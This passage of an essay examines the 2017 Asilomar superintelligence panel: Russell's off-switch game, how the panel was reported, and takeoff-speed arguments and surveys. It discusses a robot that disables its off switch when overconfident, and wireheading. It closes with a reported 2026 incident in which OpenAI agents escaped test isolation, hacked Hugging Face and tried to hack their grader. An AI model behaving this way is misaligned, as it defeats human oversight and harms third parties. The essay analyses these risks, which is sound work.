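The effect on the off-switch can be calculated. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth 10 to its owner if she wants them gone, and −10 if they are letters she treasures. The robot assigns a 60% probability to her wanting them gone. As Russell (2019) later described the problem, the robot can throw the papers out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off.

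If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, which is 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, she lets it continue in the 60% of cases where that is good for her and stops it in the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, which is 6. Because the robot's aim is her benefit, it does best by leaving the switch in her reach. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the average loss she prevents by stopping it.

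The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the owner makes mistakes. The last column shows the results if she stops a good action or allows a bad one 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the papers gone | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
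| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot does better to wait for its owner only if she is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it is. If her chance of error is between 1% and 10%, a robot that is 90% sure does better to wait, but one that is 99% sure does better to act, and to disable the off switch if she might use it. The general result, which Russell and his colleagues proved in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), therefore requires that the person not be too irrational.

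The same idea also deals with wireheading, in which a program that learns from rewards gets more of them by seizing control of their source. Russell's robot would treat a reward as evidence about what people want, so it would gain nothing by seizing the source and would only destroy its own evidence.

Slate Star Codex reports that the technical people at Asilomar thought uncertainty about rewards could be built in, but only by rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up. Siskind took this as a perfect example of why researchers should start early, since a young field absorbs such an idea much more easily. This is probably the best reply to Etzioni, but it is limited because Russell's theorems apply only to machines that solve the formal problem he defined, and developers may build something else. Russell knew this and planned to move the theory "gradually towards reality". He suggested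 beginning with personal assistants and smart homes, where the work would be useful even if superintelligence never came. Their makers have a commercial reason to care, which he illustrated with an imaginary headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner.

### Learning what people want

The robot defers to its owner because it is unsure what she wants, and watching people is supposed to reduce that uncertainty. After years in the house it may be 99.9% sure, and then it has little reason to let her stop it. She loses nothing if the robot is right, but the table uses the robot's own confidence, and the robot could be wrong.

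The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has pressed this objection against Russell's group. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on Siskind's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, presents it as a dialogue with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI's best guess is blue, but it isn't sure. It is uncertain, as Russell asked, but about the wrong thing, so it might let people correct the colour but never the paperclips. If its makers left people's real values out of the possibilities it considers, it can't learn them by watching people. A defender of Russell can answer that the machine should always keep some probability for possibilities that nobody has listed. That seems right, but nobody knows how to specify this precisely.

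Inconsistent behaviour makes even ordinary learning of people's values hard. For example, a man might buy cigarettes every day and say he wants to stop. He may want to smoke and say otherwise to please his wife, or he may want to stop but be weak-willed. Both explanations predict the same purchases, so a machine could watch him buy cigarettes for years without learning which is true. To tell them apart, it needs some prior assumption about how people go wrong. Evans's paper, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists among the work he presented at Asilomar, covers people who are ignorant or inconsistent, but a machine with the wrong model of their failings will still draw the wrong conclusion about their values.

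Siskind suggested counting what people say about right and wrong as behaviour too, so that the smoker's wish to stop would be evidence. He thought it was a worse problem that the theory assumes a person's values amount to a utility function, a consistent score for every outcome, because people do not have one. No set of scores can fit someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A machine that fitted scores anyway might predict our choices very well and still arrive at something we would think monstrous.

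Russell did not deny any of this. His slides describe people as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed", and note that they differ from one another. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), from the workshop earlier that week, treats people's failure to act in their own best interests as something the machine should take into account. He was optimistic because there is a vast amount of evidence about what people do and how others react, and because businesses need machines to understand values long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

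The machine also does not need to know our values exactly to accept correction, as long as it knows how uncertain it is. But human failings make those values harder to learn and also make the person at the switch less reliable. In the papers' example, even the 60% robot would have no reason to wait for an owner who was wrong half the time.

### Where the three stand

Russell still supports his proposal, but he has broadened his criticism. In a later set of slides, he calls the fixed objective the "standard model" of AI and blames it for harm that has already happened. Social media companies told their programs to maximise clicks. Such a program can get more clicks by making users more predictable, although he expected people to think it would learn what they want. He also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it can be made safe, so he evidently does not think his own research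 is enough.

Tallinn's opinion of government has changed more. In the earlier talk he called politics "a very blunt instrument" whose side-effects usually outweigh the intended ones, and he preferred to invest in AI companies so that he could talk about safety in their kitchens. By 2019, when Palladium published *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, he was prepared to consider such regulation. This fits his worry about abilities that appear suddenly, since officials can count large computing centres before anyone knows what the programs in them will do.

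Harris had moved closer to Bostrom and Hassabis by the time he met Brooks. At TED he mainly argued that nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and he treated the arms race as secondary. In Palm Springs he emphasized the race. Developers who are racing may not use even the time they have, which makes it still less reassuring that superintelligence might be 50 years away.

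## How the panel was watched and reported

People who missed the session could watch the video or read one of a handful of written reports, which were very selective. Reporters mostly just listed the names of Russell and Tallinn, though both were on stage as long as the other panellists. Musk appeared in nearly every report, and the organisers had already given him top billing.

### The video

The video was online about three weeks after the session. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017), a page on his website dated 30 January, introduces it as a panel discussion "featuring Sam Harris". On YouTube, the institute added "Elon Musk & Other Great Minds" to the session's title. Pepping reposted the video under the longer title on 3 February. He evidently copied the title, because his headline still contains part of the computer code for the ampersand.

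The Future of Life Institute used the plain title in its newsletter of 2 February but listed Musk first among the speakers. Harris and Chalmers also listed him first on their own websites. Alphabetical order would have put Bostrom first and Musk sixth. The organisers had an obvious reason to list Musk first, since his name was the most likely to get strangers to click.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the panel more than 300,000 views, the latest dated count. That is a lot for a nearly hour-long discussion among nine men, but two of the institute's other videos had more that year. A short video on superintelligence, based on Tegmark's book, had more than 700,000, and *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about autonomous weapons, had about 60 million.

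The view count can include people who didn't watch to the end. The quick questions come in the first three minutes, but Musk described his good future only after 33 minutes. If a tenth of the viewers stayed that long, about 30,000 people heard him. The video therefore probably spread the panel's near-unanimous "yes" much more widely than the arguments that followed.

The institute's written material had a smaller audience than the video. Its most popular article of 2017 had about 47,000 readers, and its account of how the conference produced the Asilomar principles ranked third, so the video had more than six times as many views as that account had readers. This comparison leaves out people who read the principles on their own page, for which the institute gave no figure, and people who read about them in the news.

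### The principles in the news

The institute released the principles on Monday 30 January, the same date as on Harris's page. Journalists wrote about the principles and largely ignored the panel. The institute's annual report lists *Inverse*, *Newsweek*, *Business Insider* and *The Guardian* among the outlets that covered the principles, but lists none that covered the panel.

On the day of the release, the technology news site GeekWire reported that more than 800 people had signed. It did not mention the panel but still featured Musk prominently. He had publicised the principles in a series of tweets that ended by endorsing AI built into devices that connect to the brain. GeekWire noted that the principles don't directly address human augmentation. The next day, *Elon Musk Thinks We Will Have To Use AI This Way* (2017), an item on the technology forum Slashdot, dealt mainly with those tweets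 and a device that Musk had hinted he might soon announce. Grebey's Inverse article, *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, printed all 23 principles and counted 2,337 signatories, but its headline named only Hawking and Musk.

Reporters probably preferred the principles because they had famous signatories and a text short enough to reprint, while the panel was an hour long and few had time to watch all of it. Even 33rd Square's 1 February post about the panel quoted only Kurzweil and was mostly about the principles.

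IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director had been at Asilomar, published *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I*. The article is mostly about the principles and the campaign against autonomous weapons, and its only quotation from the panel is Musk's line about superintelligence or the end of civilisation. The picture caption names Hassabis, Kurzweil, Russell and Tallinn, but the article quotes none of them.

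Journalists were treating AI risk as a story about Musk before they reported on the panel, even when they had several thousand signatories to choose from.

### Whom the reporters quoted

The table counts the words that reporters quoted from each panelist in seven write-ups, as a rough measure of the attention he received. It rounds most figures to the nearest five and leaves out quotations from books and interviews.

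| Report | What it put in front | Words quoted from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Big Think, on the "good future" | Musk's two conditions | Musk 125, Kurzweil 70, Harris 60 |
| Big Think, on cyborgs | Musk's neural interface | Musk 220 |
| Big Think, on consciousness | Chalmers's world of unconscious machines | Chalmers 210 |
| 33rd Square | Kurzweil on ethics, then the principles | Kurzweil 60 |
| Marketing AI Institute | Lessons for business | Musk 35, Selman 25, Bostrom 1 |
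| Trustless Computing Association | International governance | Hassabis 165, Musk 155, Bostrom 135, Kurzweil 95 |
| Metz | Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg | Musk 10 |

Musk has about 545 of the 1,365 quoted words, or 40%, compared with an equal share of 11%. Kurzweil is next with about 225, then Chalmers with 210. Russell and Tallinn have none.

Seven reports are a very small sample, and Big Think published three of them. Without its article on cyborgs, Musk's share falls to 28%, still two and a half times an equal share. About half of Bostrom's quoted words come from a remark about a "restricted and unified" society that he may not have made. The figures also don't show whether reporters were unfair, since Musk's share would be about proportionate if he talked for two-fifths of the session.

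What a report covered mattered as much as its length. Of Big Think's two articles about Musk, the one that quotes more presents both of his conditions for a good future and his reluctant support for regulators. Metz, writing for a much larger readership in June 2018, gave the panel three short paragraphs in a long article. He recounted the "No" joke, quoted the line about civilisation ending, and reported that Musk wanted a direct connection between brains and machines. In the next sentence, he wrote that Musk had unveiled Neuralink a few months later, with $100 million behind it. Metz left out Musk's condition that everybody should have access to AI, so Musk seems to be recommending a product, although half of his answer was about preventing dictatorship.

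The Marketing AI Institute named Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis in its headline but quoted nothing from Hassabis and only the word "probably" from Bostrom. It also recommended seeking the first-mover advantage that Bostrom and Hassabis feared, telling marketers that firms which develop the right systems first gain a "powerful, and compounding" one. This advice encourages the rush they wanted to prevent, though it may be good for a firm buying software.

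Only the Trustless Computing Association reported more than a word each from Hassabis and Bostrom. Its notes are the main written source for what they said about races and agreements. The notes also print Musk's remarks about regulators without his name, directly after Brynjolfsson's question, so a reader could easily think Brynjolfsson made them. Big Think's article on cyborgs confirms that they were Musk's by attributing the "buzzkill" remark to him.

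### The mistakes

The most serious mistake was to report the panelists' answers as arrival dates. Tegmark had asked how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Big Think wrote that superintelligence was "just a matter of when" and that the predictions "ranged from days to years", but the same sentence quoted Musk, who was clearly talking about what would happen after a machine matched the most inventive human. 33rd Square similarly wrote that Tegmark had polled the panel on "when this may happen". Its next sentence mentions hard and soft takeoff, which makes sense only if he was asking about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The Marketing AI Institute described the question correctly.

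If a panelist expected human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence three years later, his forecast for superintelligence would be 2043, but a reader who counted the three years from the 2017 panel would think he had said 2020.

The Trustless Computing Association made the strongest claim, writing that all nine panelists agreed superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". Chalmers is very unlikely to have agreed, since two years later he ruled it out for the next fifty years. No respondent in Etzioni's survey had predicted superintelligence within a decade.

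The association then concluded that the panelists "therefore" mostly agreed on an urgent need for international governance. The panel offered some support for governance, but for a different reason. By Harris's argument, a panelist could expect superintelligence in 2100 and still want governments to start work now.

Big Think made several smaller errors. Two of its articles call Hassabis's company "MIT's DeepMind", perhaps because Tegmark, who is at MIT, appears in the same paragraph. Its article on Chalmers correctly says that DeepMind belongs to Google. All three articles give the panel's title as the name of the conference, but the Future of Life Institute's programme lists it as the title of Saturday afternoon's session.

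Big Think's account made the panel seem more representative than it was. A reader would think that the whole meeting had been about superintelligence and that "most" of the conference's participants had agreed it would come. The institute counted 146 participants, and nine people selected for the panel had said so. Most of the programme was about other subjects.

Metz may have accidentally misled readers about LeCun and Etzioni. He named the two sceptics among the "heavy hitters" at Asilomar, then described the round of "Yes" answers without listing the nine panelists. A reader who didn't know who was on stage could reasonably conclude that the two had also said "Yes".

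Big Think also misrepresented Musk, the speaker it quoted most. Its article on cyborgs says that Musk thinks our fears of future technology are "largely irrelevant" because we are already cyborgs, and its article on Chalmers says that Musk finds it "rather pointless to be concerned". Musk had used the cyborg comparison to introduce his bandwidth problem, not to dismiss concern. He sees the end of civilisation as the alternative to superintelligence, and Big Think's third article quotes him saying so.

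### Respectability and Musk

Metz's article contains the best-known claim that attitudes had changed. Allan Dafoe, a director of the programme on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, told him that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Metz put the remark right after mentioning the gathering on the Californian coast, but Dafoe was talking about discussion of AI risk in general, not the panel or its coverage. His job also gave him a reason to be pleased with how that discussion was going.

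Even if he was right about the change, the panel probably caused little of it. Selman says the change was under way some years earlier, and Bostrom's book and AlphaGo's victories also came before the panel. Metz adds that public anger at Facebook in 2018 did "plenty" to make people think about the unintended consequences of technology.

Tegmark had good reason to promote his own panel, but he gave the credit to the principles. In the annual report, he called the conference a milestone in "mainstreaming AGI safety" because leading AI researchers had signed principles that explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk. That explanation seems plausible to me only up to a point, since signing takes little effort. But the signatures of 1,273 researchers would help a student persuade a doubtful professor more than a video with Musk's name in the title.

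Opposition to these worries also continued after the panel. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" in a live video, and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". When Metz's article appeared, that reply had about 36,000 likes, compared with about 3,100 for Musk's 2014 recommendation of Bostrom's book. Musk had become more famous in the meantime, which explains some of the difference, but a quarrel between two billionaires also attracts more attention than a book recommendation.

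Reports also still referred to films. GeekWire wrote of a "Terminator-style takeover", Grebey hoped the principles would prevent the rise of Skynet (the machine villain in those films), and Big Think imagined the Borg from *Star Trek*. Metz listed three films to explain Musk's fears and wrote that superintelligence "still feels like science fiction", a few paragraphs before quoting Dafoe.

Musk's fame must have brought many of the video's 300,000 views, and Metz thought that few people who warned about AI had as much credibility in the technology business. But his fame also gave an easy target to critics such as Etzioni, who said that the people on Musk's side were not AI researchers. Russell and Selman were obvious counterexamples, though only about 25 of the 1,365 words that reporters quoted were theirs. Someone who knew the panel only from the press therefore had little reason to doubt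 Etzioni's description.

People with a closer interest remembered other speakers. Patrick Lin singled out Kurzweil in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. In October 2022, the futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted Big Think's article about Chalmers on his website, describing it as "from 2017 but very pertinent". ChatGPT came out the following month, and millions of people were soon talking to it and wondering whether it was conscious.

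## Days or years: how fast human-level AI would become superintelligence

Tegmark also asked how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. According to 33rd Square, he told the panel that the timescale makes a huge difference and contrasted a hard (fast) takeoff with a soft (slow) one.

Most of the panelists expected human-level AI to take years to become superintelligent, but it is unclear how many disagreed. The Marketing AI Institute writes that "others" expected days, though it quotes only Musk. 33rd Square describes Musk as the only dissenter from a consensus. If anybody else said "days", it was probably Bostrom. According to a comparison of forecasts on the website Reducing Suffering, he thought human-level AI might take up to a century but expected superhuman AI to follow shortly afterwards.

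Musk said that once a machine is as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it could be cleverer than all of humanity combined within "a matter of days". He may have been entertaining the audience, and he described a possibility rather than a forecast, but the remark fits his other views. His starting point is also later than Tegmark's. A machine might take years to go from matching a typical professional to matching the best inventor alive, and Musk did not mention that period. Reducing Suffering quotes a similar point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought in 2010 that a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. So Musk and the panelists who said "years" may have disagreed less than it seemed.

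Selman expected machines to overtake people in some areas well before others, and Kurzweil expected people to argue for years about whether human-level AI had arrived. If either was right, it will be hard to say when the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence begins.

### How the feedback works out

The case for a short gap rests on recursive self-improvement. Suppose that after human-level AI arrives, its makers take a year to double the speed of AI research. People and machines together then do twice as much work each month. How long the next doubling takes depends on how much work it requires, because later discoveries may be easier or harder to find. The table shows ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster.

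| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 3 months | 16 months |
| The same | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | just under 4 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 15 months | 33 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 113 years |

Each doubling takes less time than the last if each discovery takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and more time if it takes more than twice as much. Two people who both believe in recursive self-improvement can therefore expect takeoffs of four years and thirty-three years, just because one thinks each discovery takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and the other thinks 2.5 times.

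No row in the table gives Musk's "days". The first doubling alone takes a year, so all ten must take at least that long, however easy the later discoveries are. If every doubling needs the same work, finishing all ten in a week would require the first to take three and a half days, about a hundred times faster than in the table.

This could happen if developers can copy the system. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a laboratory that has just trained one can probably run many copies. A laboratory with a thousand human researchers and a hundred thousand copies of equal ability would have about a hundred times as much labour as before. Musk's figure therefore holds only if a hundred times the labour produces results a hundred times as fast. That seems unlikely, since researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for the same experiments.

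### Waiting for experiments

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months because researchers spend eight months thinking and programming and four months waiting for test results. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the doubling takes 4.8 months. If AI does that part instantly, the doubling still takes four months, so research goes at most three times as fast. At four months each, ten doublings would take more than three years.

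The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions this obstacle when it discusses AI's effect on AI research. Researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model's performance, and they also have to manage goals that nobody has stated clearly.

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that better researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If each generation of AI also halved the wait for experiments, the waits would last four months, then two, then one, and would never total more than eight months. So the disagreement depends partly on whether experiments get shorter as the researchers get smarter. They probably do up to a point, but nobody can be sure that a method works in a large model without training a large model.

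Computing power may also hold research back. In his earlier slides on the intelligence explosion, Selman attributed the sudden acceleration in progress to more computing power and data. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more of both to work well. Faster thinking in 1990 would not have produced the necessary chips. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years.

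But Selman's history can also support the case for a fast takeoff. He noted that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. Once the hardware existed, this old idea became powerful quite quickly. If human-level AI arrives when the world already has enormous data centres but uses them inefficiently, it might make rapid progress by improving software alone. On this view, the later human-level AI arrives, the faster the takeoff may be, because more computing power will be available.

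AI researchers lean slightly towards computing power as the limit. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking them to imagine that only half as much of one of five inputs had been available over the previous decade: researchers' effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding or better algorithms. Respondents thought that progress would have suffered most from a smaller fall in computing costs, and least from less effort by researchers or less progress in algorithms. If they are right, adding machine researchers would speed up progress less than the table assumes. But the differences between the inputs were fairly small, and suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The effect of halving researchers' effort is also a poor guide to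 the effect of having a hundred times as many researchers.

### Selman's uneven process

Selman told the panel that AI would go beyond human abilities in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time". He added, "It will be an uneven process."

He had thought about the speed of takeoff more than most of the panelists. The Future of Life Institute's *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023) describes a $24,950 grant for him to study how quickly AI would pass from human-level to superhuman ability in "different categories of cognition". He used computational complexity theory, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

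For some problems, each extra element doubles the number of steps, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements in the same time. But it can sort a list almost a thousand times as long. A thousandfold increase in speed would therefore greatly improve some abilities and barely affect others.

We can infer less about takeoff from the theory than this suggests, because the theory usually concerns the worst case and an exact answer. In *Scaling-up AI Systems*, their slides for the workshop before the conference, Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017) placed games like Go in one of the hardest classes. But AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol without finding perfect play, and we can infer little from a problem's difficulty about how far people are from the best practical answer.

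The slides also gave reasons for hope that people could keep up with the machines' reasoning. Selman and his colleagues had found that a few dozen key variables often explain the solution to a problem with millions of them, so a machine could point these out. As a test, the slides described an eight-gigabyte computer proof that sequences of plus and minus ones can have a certain kind of balance with 1,160 terms but not with 1,161, with the conjecture that a version people could follow probably exists. If such explanations are common, human researchers could check a machine's work for longer before they had to trust it or stop it, which would make a slow takeoff easier to manage.

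Selman later gave an example of unevenness on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His group worked on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Older programs could manage about a hundred pushes, but some puzzles need 1,500 to 2,000. The group trained a neural network that solved them, then discovered that it had not learned the general concept of a corner. A human player learns in about a minute that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, but the network avoided only the particular corners where this had already happened. Selman said his students did not believe this until they ran the experiment.

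The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether superintelligence would come weeks, months or years after AGI. Selman gave no timescale. He could imagine machines vastly better than people at mathematics and scientific discovery, but he doubted that any machine would dominate us in everything. He compared this to having dinner with someone much cleverer than you, who may be impressive on some topics and ordinary on the rest. He was not sure a superintelligence would have anything superintelligent to say about income inequality. Perry objected that a superintelligence could run 10,000 simulated human minds inside itself, which would surely make it better at everything.

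Selman is right that no amount of intelligence will make people agree about what is fair, but a machine could still be much better than any economist at predicting what a new tax would do. His doubt matters less for the speed of takeoff than for the definition of superintelligence. A machine only has to be good at AI research to speed up that research, even if it is poor at conversation.

Uneven progress can even shorten the gap that Tegmark asked about. Suppose intelligence consists of ten skills, AI reaches the human level in one more of them each year, and each skill then doubles every year. When the last skill reaches the human level in year 10, the first is already 512 times better than a person's. If superintelligence means being ten times better than people in nine of the ten skills, it arrives about two years and four months later, more than eleven years after the first skill reached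 the human level. If the last skill instead takes until year 15, the AI becomes superintelligent before it reaches the human level in every skill. Someone who looked only at the gap would call this a very fast takeoff, even though people would have had years of warning.

Open Philanthropy, one of the conference's sponsors, makes a similar point in a 2016 review of forecasts. It expects that when a machine matches people in the last occupation on any list, it will already be vastly better than them at many of the others, so AI might seem to "woosh" past human level. The exception is if the skills most useful for improving AI come last. The feedback from AI improving AI would then start late, although a fast takeoff could still follow.

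### Kurzweil's late recognition

Kurzweil told the panel that people dismiss each advance as not really AI, as they did with chess, Go and self-driving cars, and he called AI "the field of things we haven't done yet". He expected the same when AGI arrives, with much controversy. Big Think quotes him as saying that by the time the controversy settled, people would realise that AGI had "been around for a few years".

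Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, people agree in 2033 that it has arrived, and superintelligence follows in 2034. The gap is four years, but to most people it would seem like one. An agreement like the one Hassabis wanted, in which developers wait three years to verify their systems, would start three years late if it took effect only once everyone accepted that AGI existed.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) open an essay on the intelligence explosion by quoting the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought computers would be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". If Vinge and Kurzweil are both right, AI could pass the human level before people agree that it has reached it.

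Kurzweil's examples do not show that people will wrongly dismiss a machine that has general intelligence, because the people who said that chess programs and AlphaGo lacked it were right.

The definitions provide better evidence for his prediction. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do so for every occupation. Although these events sound nearly the same, the combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the difference of almost seventy years. Some respondents may have considered physical work, or whether employers would adopt the machines, only when asked about occupations. If experts give such different dates for such similar events, they will probably also disagree about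 whether either has happened.

According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, Kurzweil still expects AGI by 2029, but thinks that AI may need a few more years to surpass the best people at some key skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. A sceptic could cite those skills to deny that AGI had arrived. The millionfold increase he predicts by 2045 is about twenty doublings, so if it began in 2029, intelligence would have to double roughly every ten months. That is very fast by historical standards, but it would still be a slow takeoff, lasting sixteen years.

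### What AI researchers expected

The panel's nine answers can be compared with those from a much larger survey. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21%) replied. Katja Grace, who led the survey, was also at Asilomar. According to Conn, she and Selman sat on a workshop panel about fast, slow or no takeoff three days before the superintelligence panel.

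Respondents to the survey estimated what would happen within two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks by then, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median estimate for explosive improvement in the world's technology within the same two years was 20%.

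The second figure is higher than the first, so respondents apparently thought technology could take off without any vastly superhuman machine. This makes sense if large numbers of human-level machines would be enough, as in the earlier argument about copying.

A few years before the panel, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of experts about the time between human-level AI and superintelligence for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The second survey in Grace's series, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, also covered the thirty years after human-level AI.

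| Survey | What would follow human-level AI | Within | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 2 years | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom | The same | 30 years | 75% |
| 2016 | AI vastly better than people at all tasks | 2 years | 10% |
| 2016 | Explosive improvement in global technology | 2 years | 20% |
| 2022 | AI vastly better than people at all professions | 30 years | 60% |
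| 2022 | Dramatic speed-up in global technology, for example tenfold | 30 years | 80% |

The typical respondent would have thought Musk's "days" very unlikely, since even two years seemed unlikely. The surveys only partly support the panelists who said "years". Apparently nobody on the panel said "decades", but the median respondent in 2022 gave a 40% chance that vastly superhuman AI would take more than thirty years or never come.

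The answers also depend on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences on general AI gave a median of 90% for superintelligence within thirty years, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50%. The panel resembled the first group more than the second. Grace and her colleagues compared those who replied to their 2016 survey with a sample of those who had not, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. The respondents could still have included too many people with strong opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the same problem and of how much a question's wording changes the answers.

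The 2016 respondents also expected machines to take over their own job very late. The median estimate for automating the work of an AI researcher was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. For surgeons, the medians ranged from 31 to 46 years. The difference may be partly vanity, since people probably know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs. If the estimates for AI researchers were right, feedback would start very late, which is the exception Open Philanthropy had described.

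The 2,778 respondents to the third survey, in 2023, gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. The expected date for machines that beat people at every task moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. The share of respondents who thought an argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct changed little, from 51% in 2016 to 54% in 2022. Chatbots seem to have changed researchers' minds about when human-level AI will come, but the surveys up to 2022 were too early to show whether they also changed opinions on how fast superintelligence would follow.

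### AI research with AI

Since the panel, AI systems have begun to do some of the work of AI research, so the feedback loop is no longer only theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described the evidence on how much they speed up that research as mixed. It cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, if AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects.

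Making six years of progress in two would be a threefold speed-up, which was also the limit in the earlier example where experiments took a third of the time. That would be an enormous change, but far smaller than ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. Even the optimistic forecasters thought a threefold speed-up unlikely, although they were asked only about the next few years.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive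 growth than those at the leading laboratories.

Laboratory staff are worth listening to because they can see unreleased systems. But they have also chosen to work at companies that bet on rapid progress, and may own shares in them. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how much each of these factors shapes their views. According to Field and colleagues, AI systems had not yet been able to improve themselves recursively at the time, so the interviewees were still predicting.

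### What would settle the question

Faster progress alone would not show that the feedback is strong, because laboratories have been spending more on computing power and staff every year. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and its models improve 1.5 times as fast, the speedup may come from AI doing research or from the added computing power alone. A fair test would hold computing power and human staff constant while AI did more of the research, and measure how long each equal improvement took. Companies have little reason to hold spending constant for an experiment, but they could compare teams that use AI heavily with similar teams that don't.

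Going by the table, if the first doubling takes twelve months and the second takes nine, the takeoff is on course to last a few years, or decades if the second takes fifteen. Two measurements are few, and an easy discovery could distort either, but they would be better evidence than another survey. Researchers would also need to record how much of each doubling was spent waiting for experiments, since a constant wait would eventually cancel the gains from faster thinking.

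Kurzweil's dispute would be easier to settle if people wrote down the tests for human-level AI in advance and agreed not to change them. Selman's Sokoban player shows that these tests should cover abilities so basic that nobody would think to ask about them.

Outsiders may not see these measurements in time, because only the laboratories can make most of them. The people Field and colleagues interviewed worried most about power concentrating in a few hands and about AI speeding up research out of public view. A takeoff lasting years would leave time to make and publish the measurements, but the one Musk described would not, because all its doublings would happen within a week.

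## Whether the panel's proposals for control have held up

The panelists who worried about control relied on different safeguards. Russell hoped for a technical solution, a machine that stays unsure what people want and so lets them correct it. Bostrom hoped the leading developer would be able to slow down, and Hassabis hoped the leading developers would agree to slow down. Musk reluctantly wanted public regulation, and also wanted everyone to have AI and be able to keep up with it. Events since then, mostly in the second half of 2026, have tested each of these hopes to some extent.

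None of the systems involved is a superintelligence. A safeguard that fails against a weaker system will probably fail against a stronger one, but a safeguard that works today may not work against a system clever enough to get round it. The events of 2026 can therefore be strong evidence against a proposal but only weak evidence for it, and they mainly concern institutions and early methods.

### Technical control

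In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, they got out to the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He runs a rival company, Anthropic, but says similar, less severe incidents happened there too.

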